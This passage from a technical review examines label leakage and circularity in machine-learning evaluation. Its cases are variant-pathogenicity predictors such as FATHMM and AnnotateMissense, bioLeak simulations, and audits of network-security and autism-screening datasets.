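Perlich's example with 100 items is a reason to be cautious about that conclusion. It satisfies the condition in *CORE-STACK+*, yet the labels could be inferred from the scores because each score depended on the share of positives among the other items. The condition applies to one row with the other folds held fixed, whereas the second model compares rows from different folds. Most of Roth's datasets were much larger, and the cross-validation was stratified, which gives every fold nearly the same share of positives. The second model therefore probably had little leaked information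 to use.

Out-of-fold construction also protects only against leakage from first-layer models that the developer trains. A developer who downloads an existing variant predictor's scores can't produce out-of-fold versions without retraining that predictor for every fold, so Roth's result isn't evidence that downloaded scores are safe.

### A label-derived column in a correct split

Of the three studies, only *bioLeak* inserts a column that is a proxy for the label. Its worked example simulates 40 people measured three times each, for 120 rows. Each row is a case or a control, and the three ordinary features are random noise. The split correctly keeps all of a person's rows in the same fold. Logistic regression scores an AUROC of 0.54, close to guessing.

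The example then adds a column with the share of each person's three rows that are cases. On the same folds, the AUROC rises to 0.92, with a standard deviation of 0.054 across folds. Keeping all of a person's rows in the same fold doesn't prevent this leakage, because the column is computed from the test person's own labels. A value of 0 or 1 gives the label of all three rows.

Most of this rise would occur even without any real difference between people. If a fair coin toss decided each label, a case row would have a count of one plus the number of cases in the person's other two rows, while a control row would have only the number in the other two. A random case would have a higher count than a random control 68.75% of the time, and the two would tie 25% of the time. Counting ties as half gives an AUROC of 0.81.

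One simulated dataset of 120 rows isn't enough to estimate the general size of the effect, but *bioLeak* also reports simulations on 9,000 datasets of 100 to 1,000 rows, all with penalised logistic regression. In the datasets with some real signal, the clean models had an average AUROC of 0.75. Including a column of personal averages raised this by 0.089, and including a slightly noisy copy of the outcome raised it by 0.244. The size of the effect depends heavily on how much information about the label the added column carries.

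In a test on real data, *bioLeak* predicted three-year survival from 2,015 samples in 14 ovarian cancer studies. Adding three leaking columns, including a much noisier copy of the outcome, raised the AUROC from 0.717 to 0.810 on the same five folds. The standard deviation between folds was about 0.025 with or without them. A developer who saw only the 0.810 would have little reason to suspect leakage, because it is a believable score for a good model.

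### Whether shuffling the labels exposes such a column

A common check for leakage is to shuffle the labels and retrain the model. *PRAISE* (2026), a guide for scientists who want to reuse published models without programming, recommends this check when a score is unexpectedly high. Shuffling destroys the relation between features and labels, so the AUROC should fall to about 0.5. A much higher score may indicate leakage or an error in the procedure.

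The test can't identify the column in the worked example. The personal averages come from the original labels and don't change when the developer shuffles the labels. They have no relation to the new labels, so the retrained model falls to chance, just as a clean model would. The test can catch a leak that the program recreates from the shuffled labels. If the program recalculated the personal averages after the shuffle, the AUROC would stay near 0.81 and reveal the leak. The test would also miss a curator's disease flag, because the program can't recalculate a curator's judgment from shuffled labels.

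*bioLeak* has a faster version of the test that keeps the model's predictions, shuffles only the labels it compares them with, and reports the gap between the real score and the shuffled ones. The package's manual page, *audit_leakage*, says that a large gap suggests signal beyond random labels, and that the results prove neither leakage nor its absence. In the simulations with real signal, the fast version gave a significant result for 84.2% of the clean models. It detected the personal averages in every simulation with 250 or more rows and no real signal, but a developer with real data doesn't know whether there is real signal. All four versions of the cancer model, with and without leaking columns, had a p-value of 0.002, the lowest that 500 shuffles can give.

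The bioLeak README directs users to a different check, a scan that ranks each column by how well it predicts the outcome on its own. For a yes/no outcome, the scan scores each column as 2 × |AUROC − 0.5| and flags scores of at least 0.9, which correspond to an AUROC of at least 0.95 or at most 0.05. In further simulations without real signal, it flagged the slightly noisy copy of the outcome in all 50 runs and the personal averages in none. The noisier copy in the cancer data ranked first but scored only 0.54, so it was not flagged either.

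A second scan tests the columns jointly. When the datasets contained no real signal, it flagged 74% of the leaking ones and 6% of the clean ones, but when they contained real signal, it flagged clean ones too. Retraining without the suspect column shows how much the score depends on it, in this case by dropping from 0.92 to 0.54, but the developer has to suspect the column first.

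## Variant prediction with and without second-hand evidence

Roth's stacking result covers only first-layer models that developers train themselves. Geneticists who build variant classifiers often download scores instead, and for more than a decade they have argued about how much this second-hand evidence distorts tests.

### The task and its labels

Sequencing the protein-coding part of one person's genome yields about 50,000 variants (Liu, Yeung and colleagues, 2022, *Computational approaches for predicting variant impact*). A doctor looking for the cause of a rare disease may need to find just one of them. A missense predictor narrows the search by giving each amino-acid change a score. Its inputs can include measurements such as how conserved the position is, how much the two amino acids differ chemically and how common the variant is in the general population.

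The labels for training and testing come mainly from ClinVar. Liu and colleagues counted 1,540,318 variant records there in 2022, but only around 14,000 highly confident variants whose evidence genetic experts had evaluated. ClinVar marks the level of review with stars. One star means that at least one submitter gave reasons for the classification, two that at least two laboratories agree, and three that a recognised expert panel reviewed it (Ghosh, Oak and Plon, 2017, *Evaluation of in silico algorithms for use with ACMG/AMP clinical variant interpretation*). The other main source is the Human Gene Mutation Database (HGMD), a curated collection of disease mutations that is only partly open to the public.

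Muneeb and Ascher merged "likely pathogenic" with "pathogenic" and "likely benign" with "benign", which gave them 76,804 positives and 55,910 negatives. They left out variants with uncertain or conflicting classifications, so the remaining variants may be easier to classify.

### Predictors built from other predictors

A *meta-predictor* takes the scores of earlier predictors as inputs. REVEL, one of the best known, uses 13 of the 25 programs that Ghosh and colleagues compared. Its developers trained it on some of the ClinVar and HGMD variants available until October 2015. Adding another predictor to a model takes little work because the public database dbNSFP collects precalculated scores for missense variants.

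AnnotateMissense's inputs include scores from REVEL and three other meta-predictors, MetaSVM, MetaLR and MetaRNN, as well as from older programs. Suppose a laboratory classified a variant as pathogenic in 2014 and the variant entered REVEL's training set. REVEL would learn to give it a high score, dbNSFP would store the score, and AnnotateMissense would use it as a feature. Testing AnnotateMissense against the 2014 classification would then partly compare that classification with itself, even though no ClinVar column is among the inputs.

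This can happen even when a program's developers never used clinical labels directly. In *Variant effect predictor correlation with functional assays is reflective of clinical classification*, Livesey and Marsh (2025) class the widely used predictor CADD as clinically trained because one of its features is PolyPhen-2, which was trained on clinical labels. By this standard, 53 of the 97 predictors they examined were clinically trained.

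### Two types of circularity

Grimm, Azencott and colleagues (2015), in *The evaluation of tools used to predict the impact of missense variants*, tested ten tools on five datasets and distinguished two ways a test can overstate a predictor's accuracy. *Type 1 circularity* occurs when the same variants appear in the training data and the test data. *Type 2 circularity* occurs when the test variants are new but other variants of the same protein were in the training data. They concluded that a comparison that ignores either type can wrongly rank a tool that benefits from circularity above all others, even optimised combinations of several tools.

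Type 1 is the overlap from the earlier calculation, in which a predictor with a true accuracy of 75% appeared to be 94.2% accurate. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of the Performance of Prediction Algorithms* compared seven machine-learning predictors on data with and without this overlap. All seven scored notably higher with it, and their ranking changed.

The obvious remedy is to test only on variants that appeared after the predictor was trained. Ghosh and colleagues assembled such a set from ClinVar releases between October 2015 and December 2016. Removing the exact overlap between training and test variants is harder, because developers do not always publish their training data. *Clinical significance of genetic variation in hypertrophic cardiomyopathy*, a comparison of tools for an inherited heart disease, reports that a full check of REVEL and the predictor FATHMM was not possible, because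 their developers had used HGMD variants that they could not disclose for licensing reasons.

Type 2 is less obvious. Suppose gene P has 20 known variants, all pathogenic, and gene Q has 20, all benign. A program trained on 15 variants from each gene can label the remaining ten correctly without using the DNA change. In gene R, 15 variants are pathogenic and five are benign. Calling every variant in R pathogenic is right 75% of the time, but the specificity and MCC are both zero. Such a program can't help someone who already suspects gene R and wants to know which of its variants are harmful.

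Genes like P and Q are common in the databases. In *Predicting the Functional, Molecular, and Phenotypic Consequences of Amino Acid Substitutions*, Shihab, Gough and colleagues (2012), who developed FATHMM, used 49,532 disease-causing variants from 2,298 proteins and 36,928 neutral variants from 11,548 proteins. The first group averages about 22 variants per protein and the second about three. Even if all 2,298 proteins with disease variants also had neutral ones, 9,250 proteins in the second group, or 80%, would have no disease variant. A program that recognised the protein would therefore have a strong clue to the label.

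*Enhancing missense variant pathogenicity prediction with protein language models using VariPred* describes a test, following Grimm and colleagues, for whether a predictor relies on which protein a variant is in. The test scores the predictor on two public datasets, one where each protein has variants of a single class and one where each protein has both. A predictor that relies on the protein will do well on the first and much worse on the second. The drop could be partly because proteins with both classes are harder for every method, so it is stronger evidence of this reliance if other predictors do not show it on the same data.

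### How weighted FATHMM reproduces the majority label

FATHMM is a good example because Shihab and colleagues published it in two versions, one with information about past labels and one without. The method works as follows:

1. The program collects related protein sequences from many species and builds a hidden Markov model, a statistical profile that gives the probability of each amino acid at each position. It also looks up existing profiles of protein domains, the recurring units from which evolution assembles proteins.
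2. From the most informative profile, it reads the probability P_w of the original amino acid and P_m of the replacement. A large fall from P_w to P_m suggests damage. The unweighted version stops here and uses no disease labels.
3. The weighted version also looks up how often variants in the same domain family are disease-causing in HGMD (W_d) and neutral in the protein database UniProt (W_n). It adds 1 to each weight to avoid dividing by zero.
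4. The weights shift the score, and the program calls a variant harmful if the result is below −1.5. The cutoff for the unweighted version is −3.0.

A simplified version, which treats the weights as plain counts, shows what the third step can do:

weighted score ≈ amino-acid term + ln( (W_n + 1) / (W_d + 1) )

In an invented example, one family has 49 known disease variants and four neutral ones, and another has four disease variants and 49 neutral ones. The shift is ln((4 + 1)/(49 + 1)) = −2.30 in the first family and +2.30 in the second. The amino-acid terms in the table are also invented.

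| Amino-acid change | Amino-acid term | Family with mostly disease variants | Family with mostly neutral variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | −3.5 | −5.8, harmful | −1.2, neutral |
| Mild | −0.5 | −2.8, harmful | +1.8, neutral |

The family determines the prediction in all four cases, as the database tag did in the earlier example. If one well-studied gene supplies most of a family's known variants, the family's majority label is that gene's majority label. This can happen even if the new variant is not in HGMD, because the label comes from the family's other variants.

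On VariBench, a benchmark of 40,470 variants from 9,684 proteins, the weights raised FATHMM's accuracy from 69% to 86% and its MCC from 0.38 to 0.72. That put it ahead of every other method in the comparison. On a second benchmark, SwissVar, the MCC rose from 0.43 to 0.65, although Shihab and colleagues had also used SwissVar to choose the cutoffs.

They then ran a third test on 267 variants in four cancer genes and reported the results for each gene separately, so recognising the gene would not help a classifier.

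| Gene | Version | Specificity | Sensitivity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRCA1 | Unweighted | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.605 |
| BRCA1 | Weighted | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.585 |
| MSH2 | Unweighted | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.785 |
| MSH2 | Weighted | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.645 |
| MLH1 | Unweighted | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.740 |
| MLH1 | Weighted | 0.24 | 0.97 | 0.605 |

The weighted version does worse in all three genes. In MLH1, it calls nearly everything harmful, including about three-quarters of the neutral variants. In BRCA1, it errs the other way. Both changes look like the effect of adding a constant to every score in the gene. In the fourth gene, TP53, it found every disease variant, but only one neutral variant fell in a conserved domain, so its specificity there means little. Three years before Grimm and colleagues described the two types of circularity, Shihab and colleagues remarked that, perhaps surprisingly,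 trained methods generally did worse than untrained ones on these genes. The sample is small, so the exact figures matter less than their direction.

Someone sorting 50,000 variants from thousands of genes can legitimately use the weights, because disease genes differ from other genes and the weights will be available for any new variant in a known family. But an MCC of 0.72 on pooled genes does not show that the program can tell harmful changes from harmless ones within a gene.

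### Gene-function terms in SNPs&GO

SNPs&GO, another predictor in the VariBench comparison, uses curated descriptions of gene function from the Gene Ontology (GO) as inputs. GO is a standard vocabulary for what a gene's product does, where in the cell it acts and which processes it takes part in.

GO terms can help a classifier predict the label even though, unlike a disease flag, they do not mention disease. They describe the gene, so every variant in the gene has the same terms. If most training variants in genes with a certain term are pathogenic, a classifier can learn to call any variant in such a gene pathogenic. The terms then work much like FATHMM's weights, and a rare combination of terms can identify a single gene. Disease genes also tend to attract more research, so even the number of terms may help predict the label.

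On VariBench, SNPs&GO had an accuracy of 82% and an MCC of 0.65. Only weighted FATHMM had a higher MCC. The benchmark did not include a version of SNPs&GO without GO terms, so these figures cannot be used to measure how much the terms contributed. SNPs&GO was also one of the seven predictors whose scores rose with type 1 overlap in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of the Performance of Prediction Algorithms*, so some of its advantage may be unrelated to gene function.

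### Removing groups of features from AnnotateMissense

Muneeb and Ascher ran several *ablations*, or feature-removal tests, to find out how much AnnotateMissense depends on predictors that may have learned from ClinVar, HGMD or overlapping clinical databases. They first dropped ClinVar's disease names, review status, disease-database codes and record identifiers. They then trained up to six kinds of model on seven sets of features, always using the same 132,714 variants. The best model with all 303 features was XGBoost, which builds a series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it.

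| Features | Number | Best MCC of any model | MCC of XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 303 | 0.9411 | 0.9411 |
| Without AlphaMissense and ESM scores | 302 | 0.9409 | 0.9403 |
| Without earlier predictors and population frequencies | 100 | 0.7582 | 0.7198 |
| Without clinically overlapping evidence | 100 | 0.7326 | 0.7191 |
| Features computed from the DNA and protein sequence only | 41 | 0.5120 | 0.5070 |
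| Sequence, functional annotations and categories | 56 | 0.5113 | 0.5096 |
| Conservation, functional annotations and categories | 41 | 0.4989 | 0.4952 |

Because the classes are nearly balanced, an MCC of 0.94 corresponds to roughly three errors in 100 variants, and an MCC of 0.72 to roughly 14. Removing both the second-hand evidence and the population frequencies therefore increases the error rate four- to fivefold.

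The figure of 0.7582, from a neural network for tables called TabNet, may be unreliable. Its standard deviation across the five folds is 0.10, compared with 0.002 when TabNet had all the features. One fold at 0.936, TabNet's average with all the features, and four at about 0.714 would give almost exactly the published average and standard deviation. A second neural network shows the same pattern. Muneeb and Ascher mention a file caching problem that led them to omit a third network's results from the ablations. A similar problem that put all the features into one fold would explain these numbers, though they do not report one. The results for XGBoost (0.720) and for FLAML (0.731), which automatically chooses among tree-based models, barely vary between folds and are safer estimates.

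The two sets of 100 features are also not independent tests. Muneeb and Ascher describe the second as a more conservative control that excludes any tool known to overlap with clinical databases. But both sets leave out the earlier predictors, and XGBoost scores almost the same on each, so the results do not show how much the clinically trained tools contribute compared with other predictors.

### Why removing one redundant source changes little

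AlphaMissense is a missense predictor from Google DeepMind, and ESM is a family of language models that learn from protein sequences which amino acids are likely at each position. Leaving them out lowered the best MCC by 0.0002. This small drop does not show that they add nothing, or that predictor outputs in general do not matter.

A small model makes the reason clear. Suppose that k columns all measure the same underlying quantity, each with its own independent noise, and that the noise varies as much as the quantity does. The average of the columns then correlates with the quantity at

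r = √( k / (k + 1) )

With 20 columns, r is 0.976, and removing one lowers it only to 0.975. With a single column, r is 0.707, and removing that column leaves nothing to predict from. The effect of removing a source depends on what remains, so a developer has to remove together all the columns that carry the same information. In AnnotateMissense, about twenty other predictors remained after AlphaMissense and ESM were removed, along with "consensus" features computed from predictors' votes.

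The ablation may also have left traces of the two sources in the data, because it reduced the number of features by only one, from 303 to 302.

Removing AlphaMissense and ESM is also a poor test of circularity. Livesey and Marsh classify AlphaMissense as tuned on general-population data but not trained directly on clinical verdicts, and ESM models as using no human population data. Removing these two leaves the clinically trained meta-predictors in place, so one would expect a near-zero effect even if copied verdicts accounted for much of the 0.94.

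### Two readings of the drop

Muneeb and Ascher conclude that accurate classification needs several kinds of evidence. Neither conservation nor sequence features are enough alone, and earlier predictors add information about protein structure and evolution that the simpler columns lack. On this reading, the fall from 0.94 to about 0.72 measures the value of combining sources. The inputs excluded the direct ClinVar fields, and the model still worked on newer variants. Muneeb and Ascher also advise against treating AnnotateMissense as an entirely independent model of clinical truth.

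The same numbers could also reflect circularity. Many of the removed predictors were trained on ClinVar or HGMD, so their scores for these variants partly repeat the labels. Muneeb and Ascher balanced the folds by class, which does not keep variants of one gene together, and FATHMM is among the inputs. A comparison in the supplement fits this explanation well. MetaRNN, a single input column, agrees with ClinVar at an MCC of 0.883 on the 101,375 variants it classifies, while the older SIFT reaches 0.538. MetaRNN could simply be a much better program, but this test cannot establish that because MetaRNN may have been trained on the same variants.

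The ablation removes good evidence along with bad, because a predictor's score may combine a real analysis of protein structure with memorized old verdicts. The drop of about 0.22 for XGBoost is therefore an upper bound on how much copied verdicts in those columns inflated the cross-validated score, and the actual inflation could be much smaller.

Population frequency makes the interpretation harder still. It is a measurement, and a variant that many healthy people carry is unlikely to cause a severe childhood disease. But curators also use it to label variants. Livesey and Marsh note that under the guidelines of the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG) and the Association for Molecular Pathology (AMP), a frequency above 5% in a reference population is enough on its own to classify a variant as benign. For these variants, the frequency nearly defines the label. Muneeb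 and Ascher removed frequencies and earlier predictors in one step, so it is unknown how much each contributed to the drop.

### The test on newer variants

Newer labels offer a better test, since an old predictor cannot have memorised labels that did not yet exist. Muneeb and Ascher took a later ClinVar release and removed every variant in the older one. Of the remaining variants labelled simply "pathogenic" or "benign", 298,353 had predictions (138,441 pathogenic and 159,912 benign). The MCC on these variants was 0.7613.

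The fall from 0.94 to 0.76 fits the circular reading, but differences in the models or the variants could also have lowered the score. The lower figure is close to what the models without second-hand evidence achieved on the older variants. Reweighting the new results to the older set's share of pathogenic variants gives an MCC of about 0.765, so the different mix of classes does not explain the fall. However, for the newer variants Muneeb and Ascher used a final XGBoost model that they had trained separately, with different features, shallower trees and artificial extra examples to balance the classes. The newer variants may also be harder to classify.

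Another result from the same final model is difficult to reconcile with this one. Muneeb and Ascher compared its predictions with those of established tools on up to 21,462 ClinVar variants. On 20,723 of them, AnnotateMissense disagreed with the predictor BayesDel 30.0% of the time, and it matched the ClinVar label in only 11.3% of those disagreements. It was therefore wrong on at least 26.6% of these variants, so its accuracy was at most 73.4%, compared with 88% on the newer variants. Muneeb and Ascher attribute the result to BayesDel's close fit to clinical labels, but that does not explain why the model's own accuracy is so much lower here. Until someone explains the difference, the 0.7613 is a rough guide at best.

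The newer variants are not free of circularity either. Muneeb and Ascher excluded variants that were in the older ClinVar set, but a variant new to ClinVar may have been in HGMD for years, where the developers of an earlier predictor could have found it. *Critical assessment of missense variant effect predictors on disease-relevant variant data*, the report of a community prediction challenge, more strictly excluded every variant for which ClinVar, HGMD or UniProt had pathogenicity information before the challenge closed. Type 2 circularity remains even then, because most new variants will be in genes that curators already know.

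A more informative experiment would compare two models, differing only in their features, on the same newer variants. If the model without earlier predictors scored about 0.72 while the full model scored 0.76, most of the apparent benefit of the second-hand evidence would have disappeared on new data. If the model without them scored 0.55, the earlier predictors would be contributing a great deal beyond memorization. Muneeb and Ascher report results on the newer variants only for the final model.

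### Labels that curators assign with a predictor's help

A new label can also depend on predictors because the curator looked at them. Under the ACMG/AMP guidelines, a laboratory can count predictions as supporting evidence if all the programs it uses agree on a variant, but should ignore them if they disagree. Ghosh and colleagues cite an assessment by a consortium of sequencing projects, in which laboratories used such evidence for 39% of pathogenic classifications and 18% of benign ones.

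A classifier that reads the same predictors will then tend to agree with the curator. Testing only on later variants does not remove this circularity and may increase it. According to the challenge report, recent recommendations set thresholds above which certain tools count as more than supporting evidence, so predictors may have influenced the newest labels more than the older ones.

A rough calculation limits how much this could matter for AnnotateMissense. Make the extreme assumption that predictors alone decided the label wherever a laboratory used them, and that AnnotateMissense always agreed with the result. Its measured sensitivity is 0.907, so its sensitivity on the other pathogenic variants would be

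(0.907 − 0.39) / (1 − 0.39) = 0.85

The same calculation for benign variants lowers the specificity from 0.856 to 0.82. The MCC would be about 0.67 instead of 0.76. The real effect of the older guidelines should be much smaller, because predictors were one of eight kinds of evidence and rarely decided a case alone. But if laboratories now use predictors more often, the shares of 39% and 18% are too low for the newest labels.

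There is also direct evidence that curators overrule predictors. Ghosh and colleagues found 773 variants that laboratories had classified as benign but all five of the most commonly used programs called pathogenic. These made up 10.5% of the benign variants in their set. Only 64 of the pathogenic variants, or 0.8%, were called benign by all five programs. The programs may call too many variants pathogenic, or curators may hesitate to call a variant pathogenic when every program disagrees. The second explanation would be a form of circularity that affects only one class.

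### Laboratory assays as independent labels

Muneeb and Ascher made one check that did not use clinical labels. They scored 49,990 variants of uncertain significance and grouped them by how strongly natural selection removes missense variants from the gene. The average score was 0.631 in the least tolerant genes and 0.548 in the most tolerant. Scores should be higher in less tolerant genes, but a model that had learned only which genes contain many pathogenic variants could show the same gradient. They point out that gene identity was not a feature, but FATHMM's weights carry some of the same information.

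Laboratory experiments provide labels that do not depend on a curator's verdict. In *deep mutational scanning*, researchers make thousands of versions of a protein, each with one amino acid changed, and measure how well each version works. For some proteins, they put the human gene into yeast cells that cannot grow without it and record how fast the cells with each variant multiply.

Livesey and Marsh compared 97 predictors using such data for 207,460 amino-acid changes in 36 human proteins. Type 1 circularity is much less of a risk because the assay results do not depend on clinical labels. As a precaution, they also excluded every variant found in ClinVar or in gnomAD, a large database of variants from the general population. To avoid type 2, they calculated Spearman's correlation between predictor and assay separately for each protein. This correlation compares only the order of the variants,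 so it does not change if a predictor adds the same amount to every score in a protein, as FATHMM's weights can. Five predictors had been trained on assay data, so Livesey and Marsh left out their results for the proteins involved.

| Training data | Predictors | Proteins on which this group had the best predictor | Expected from the number of predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical labels, directly or through another predictor | 53 | 7 | about 20 |
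| Tuned on population data | 6 | 9 | about 2 |
| No human clinical or population data | 38 | 20 | about 14 |

The last column assumes that each of the 97 predictors had an equal chance of coming first. Clinically trained predictors make up more than half of the 97 but came first on fewer than a fifth of the proteins. AlphaMissense accounts for nearly all the first places in the middle group.

Circularity may not explain the whole difference. Developers of clinically trained tools want to predict disease, while an assay measures whether a protein works under particular conditions, which may be irrelevant to how the disease arises. The best predictor for each protein correlated with the assay at only 0.58 on average, and at only about 0.3 for two proteins. Where an experiment had produced several sets of scores, Livesey and Marsh chose the set that agreed best with the predictors overall, which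 raises the correlations somewhat but does not obviously favour any group of predictors.

Another finding suggests that the assays measure something relevant to disease. Among predictors without direct clinical training, those that matched the assays better also better separated pathogenic from benign variants in clinical data. These predictors had no clinical labels to memorise, so memorisation can't explain the agreement. This makes it harder to attribute the clinically trained tools' poor performance on the assays to a mismatch between protein function and disease.

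The main obstacle is coverage. According to *Variant effect prediction tools assessed using independent, functional assay-based datasets*, suitable assays exist for only a minority of proteins and often cost too much for routine large-scale use. The 36 proteins in Livesey and Marsh's benchmark are still enough to compare two versions of one model. AnnotateMissense came out after that benchmark, and Muneeb and Ascher tested it against ClinVar and gene tolerance but not against assays. Ranking the variants within each of the 36 proteins with all 303 features, and again with the 100 that remain after the ablation, would test whether the extra features help to identify damaging changes, without using ClinVar as the reference.

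## Audits of published datasets and deployed systems

Laboratory assays give geneticists labels that no curator wrote. Most fields have no comparable source of labels, so an auditor usually starts with the table itself and calculates how much each column reveals about the label. This takes little computing power and works on old datasets published by others.

### Statistics for a single column

In *Provenance, Not Behaviour*, Galal (2026) calculated three such statistics for a network security benchmark. The first is a count of how often each distinct value in a column occurs under each label. The second, the *separation rate*, is the share of rows whose value in that column is *pure*, meaning that it occurs under only one label. The third, the *single-column held-out accuracy*, is the accuracy of a decision tree trained on that column alone, using 80% of the rows, and tested on the other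 20%.

The third statistic, *normalised mutual information* (NMI), measures how much a column reduces uncertainty about the label. Uncertainty here means entropy, H = −Σ p × log₂ p, where the sum runs over the shares p of the different values. For a column A and a label Y:

I(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

NMI = 2 × I(A; Y) / (H(A) + H(Y))

H(Y | A) is the average uncertainty about the label among rows with the same value in the column. Statisticians normalise mutual information in several ways, and this version matches Galal's figures.

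Chakravorty and Elsayed (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Machine Learning for Cloud Cryptojacking Detection*, use a lookup score. For each value v of a column f, they guess the label that is most common among the rows with that value. The score is the share of correct guesses:

L(f) = Σ_v (n_v / N) × max_c p(y = c | f = v)

Here n_v is the number of rows with the value v, and N is the number of all rows. If nearly all rows have the same label, even a useless column gets a high L. Chakravorty and Elsayed therefore correct for p_maj, the share of the largest class:

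L* = (L − p_maj) / (1 − p_maj)

An L* of 0.85 means that the lookup avoids 85% of the errors that someone would make by always guessing the largest class.

The next table applies the statistics to 100 invented rows, 80 negative and 20 positive. The held-out accuracy is the accuracy to expect on new rows with the same proportions.

| Column | Separation rate | Held-out accuracy | NMI | L | L* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
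| Flag that always matches the label | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Flag with three errors | 0 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| Record number, different in every row | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Same value in every row | 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |

The flag with three errors is missing from one positive and present on two negatives. Each of its values therefore appears in both classes, so its separation rate is zero even though it classifies 97% of the rows correctly. Real database tags usually contain a few mistakes, so an auditor who looked only at the separation rate would miss these tags.

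Each record number occurs only once, so it matches a single label, and a lookup table scored on the same rows used to build it is perfectly accurate. Held-out accuracy corrects this because the decision tree has never seen the record numbers in the test rows.

### A timestamp in DS2OS

Chakravorty and Elsayed applied the lookup score to DS2OS, a dataset of 357,952 records of traffic between smart devices. Because 97.2% of the traffic is normal, the score differs little between columns.

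| Column | L | L* | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| timestamp | 0.9999 | 0.998 | removed |
| value | 0.9859 | 0.497 | removed |
| accessedNodeAddress | 0.9814 | 0.335 | removed |
| destinationServiceAddress | 0.9813 | 0.333 | kept |
| operation | 0.9724 | 0.015 | removed |
| sourceLocation | 0.9720 | 0.000 | kept |

The people who made the dataset recorded the attacks in blocks of time, so the timestamp nearly gives the label. L* alone is weak evidence of this, because a column of nearly unique timestamps would score close to 1 even if the attacks were spread evenly. Retraining gives stronger evidence. An XGBoost model trained on all 12 columns detected attacks in held-out rows with an F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity) of 0.999. The F1 fell to 0.90 without the timestamp, and to just above 0.8 without the other identifiers and addresses.

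The final models used five columns, and those built from decision trees had an F1 of about 0.59. The main change from the last step of the retraining experiment was the removal of two more columns, *operation* and *accessedNodeType*, whose L* values are only 0.015 and 0.025. A column can therefore seem almost useless alone but matter a great deal in combination with others, and no single-column statistic will show this.

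These models were about 96.3% accurate, less than the 97.2% they would have scored by labeling all traffic normal. They detected 97% of the attacks, but 57% of their alarms were false.

### The spelling of zero in Edge-IIoTset

Galal audited Edge-IIoTset, a widely used dataset for detecting attacks on industrial devices. Its developers recorded normal traffic and 14 kinds of attack on a physical testbed. The smaller of its two ready-made tables has 157,800 rows, 24,301 of them normal. Published accuracies for classifiers on this dataset are commonly above 99%.

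Many fields in a network packet apply only to certain protocols. When a packet didn't use a field's protocol, the dataset's developers filled the field with a zero. But they processed the normal and attack recordings separately, and wrote the zero as "0" in one set of files and "0.0" in the other. The dataset comes with instructions to apply *one-hot encoding* to seven columns, which means replacing each column with a yes/no column for every distinct value, so "0" and "0.0" are treated as different values.

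| Column | "0": normal / attack | "0.0": normal / attack | Separation rate | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mqtt.topic | 23,055 / 0 | 0 / 133,499 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| http.request.method | 0 / 54,062 | 24,301 / 72,241 | 0.3882 | 0.8460 |

Only 1,246 rows of *mqtt.topic* contain an actual topic, and the rest hold a placeholder. Yet this column alone is enough to identify every attack, as is each of three others among the seven columns.

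The other three have the pattern of *http.request.method*, where "0" occurs only in attacks but "0.0" occurs in both classes. This column reveals the label of 39% of the rows, but its L* is exactly zero because those rows are all attacks, and always guessing "attack" already gets them right. An auditor who relied on L* would pass a column that partly reveals which file a row came from.

Galal then trained six kinds of model, first following the dataset's instructions and then using a corrected procedure. He used five-fold cross-validation, repeated three times. *Macro-F1* is the average of the F1 scores for attacks and for normal traffic.

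| Model | Macro-F1, original instructions | Macro-F1, corrected | Accuracy, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 1.0000 | 0.9503 | 0.9752 |
| Random forest | 1.0000 | 0.9343 | 0.9658 |
| Decision tree | 1.0000 | 0.9271 | 0.9610 |
| Small neural network | 0.99996 | 0.7858 | 0.9095 |
| Logistic regression | 1.0000 | 0.7567 | 0.8993 |
| Naive Bayes | 1.0000 | 0.6995 | 0.8742 |

Naive Bayes assumes that the features are independent within each class, so it can't represent the combinations of features likely to matter in detecting attacks. Galal included it as a warning sign, because if such a weak model gets a perfect score, the features probably contain the answer. After the correction, its accuracy was only about three percentage points above the 84.6% that comes from labeling everything an attack.

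The larger table has 2,219,201 rows, most of them normal, and the same four columns separate all of them. The best model's macro-F1 on this table fell from 1.0000 to 0.9612, and that of naive Bayes fell to 0.5190.

Galal's corrected procedure merged all the spellings of an absent value, removed duplicate rows, replaced long text strings with properties such as their length, and dropped any column that still separated the classes almost perfectly. He did not test every combination of these changes. But only 0.52% of the rows were duplicates, and he reports that the treatment of text strings made little difference, so merging the spellings probably accounts for most of the drop.

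It is less certain how many published results the spelling affected. Galal found that three other common ways of turning text into numbers preserve the leak. But he points out that pandas, the usual software for such tables, can convert both spellings to the same number when it loads a file, which may be why nobody noticed the difference. A researcher whose software did this before the encoding would have avoided the leak. One published study reports a table of results with no errors, but Galal could not tell whether the spelling caused them because he did not have the study's list of columns. Galal is the audit's only author, but others can easily check his work because he published a script that compares the spellings in any copy of the dataset.

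Galal also rebuilt the data from the original recordings, using one procedure for all files. In the new version, none of the seven columns has a separation rate above 0.03, and a random forest still had a balanced accuracy of 0.9988 on a random split. When he left out all normal traffic from one device during training and tested on it, balanced accuracy stayed above 0.999 for three farm sensors but fell to 0.5083, close to guessing, for a controller that uses a different protocol. A classifier can therefore fail on new kinds of traffic even when the column statistics are clean.

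### Questionnaire items that define the label

*Label leakage unmasked* (Ben Ammar and Karamti, 2026) examined two public autism-screening datasets in which the label is calculated from other columns, unlike Edge-IIoTset, where the label leaked by accident. Parents, or the people being screened, answer ten questions. The answers add up to a score, and anything above a cutoff counts as a positive screen. Earlier studies had reported accuracies above 95% on these data.

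The audit began by comparing the rule with the published label.

| Dataset | Rule | Positive label | Negative label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toddlers (1,054 records) | Score above 3 | 728 | 0 |
| | Score 3 or lower | 0 | 326 |
| Older children and adults (6,075 records) | Score 6 or higher | 1,804 | 1,076 |
| | Score below 6 | 0 | 3,195 |

For toddlers, the rule reproduces every label. For the older group, it catches every positive but wrongly marks 1,076 negatives as positive. Treating this yes/no rule as a column gives an L* of 0.40 for the older group, so an auditor using a high threshold would miss the label's clear dependence on the score. When the rule is documented, comparing the label with it is a more direct test.

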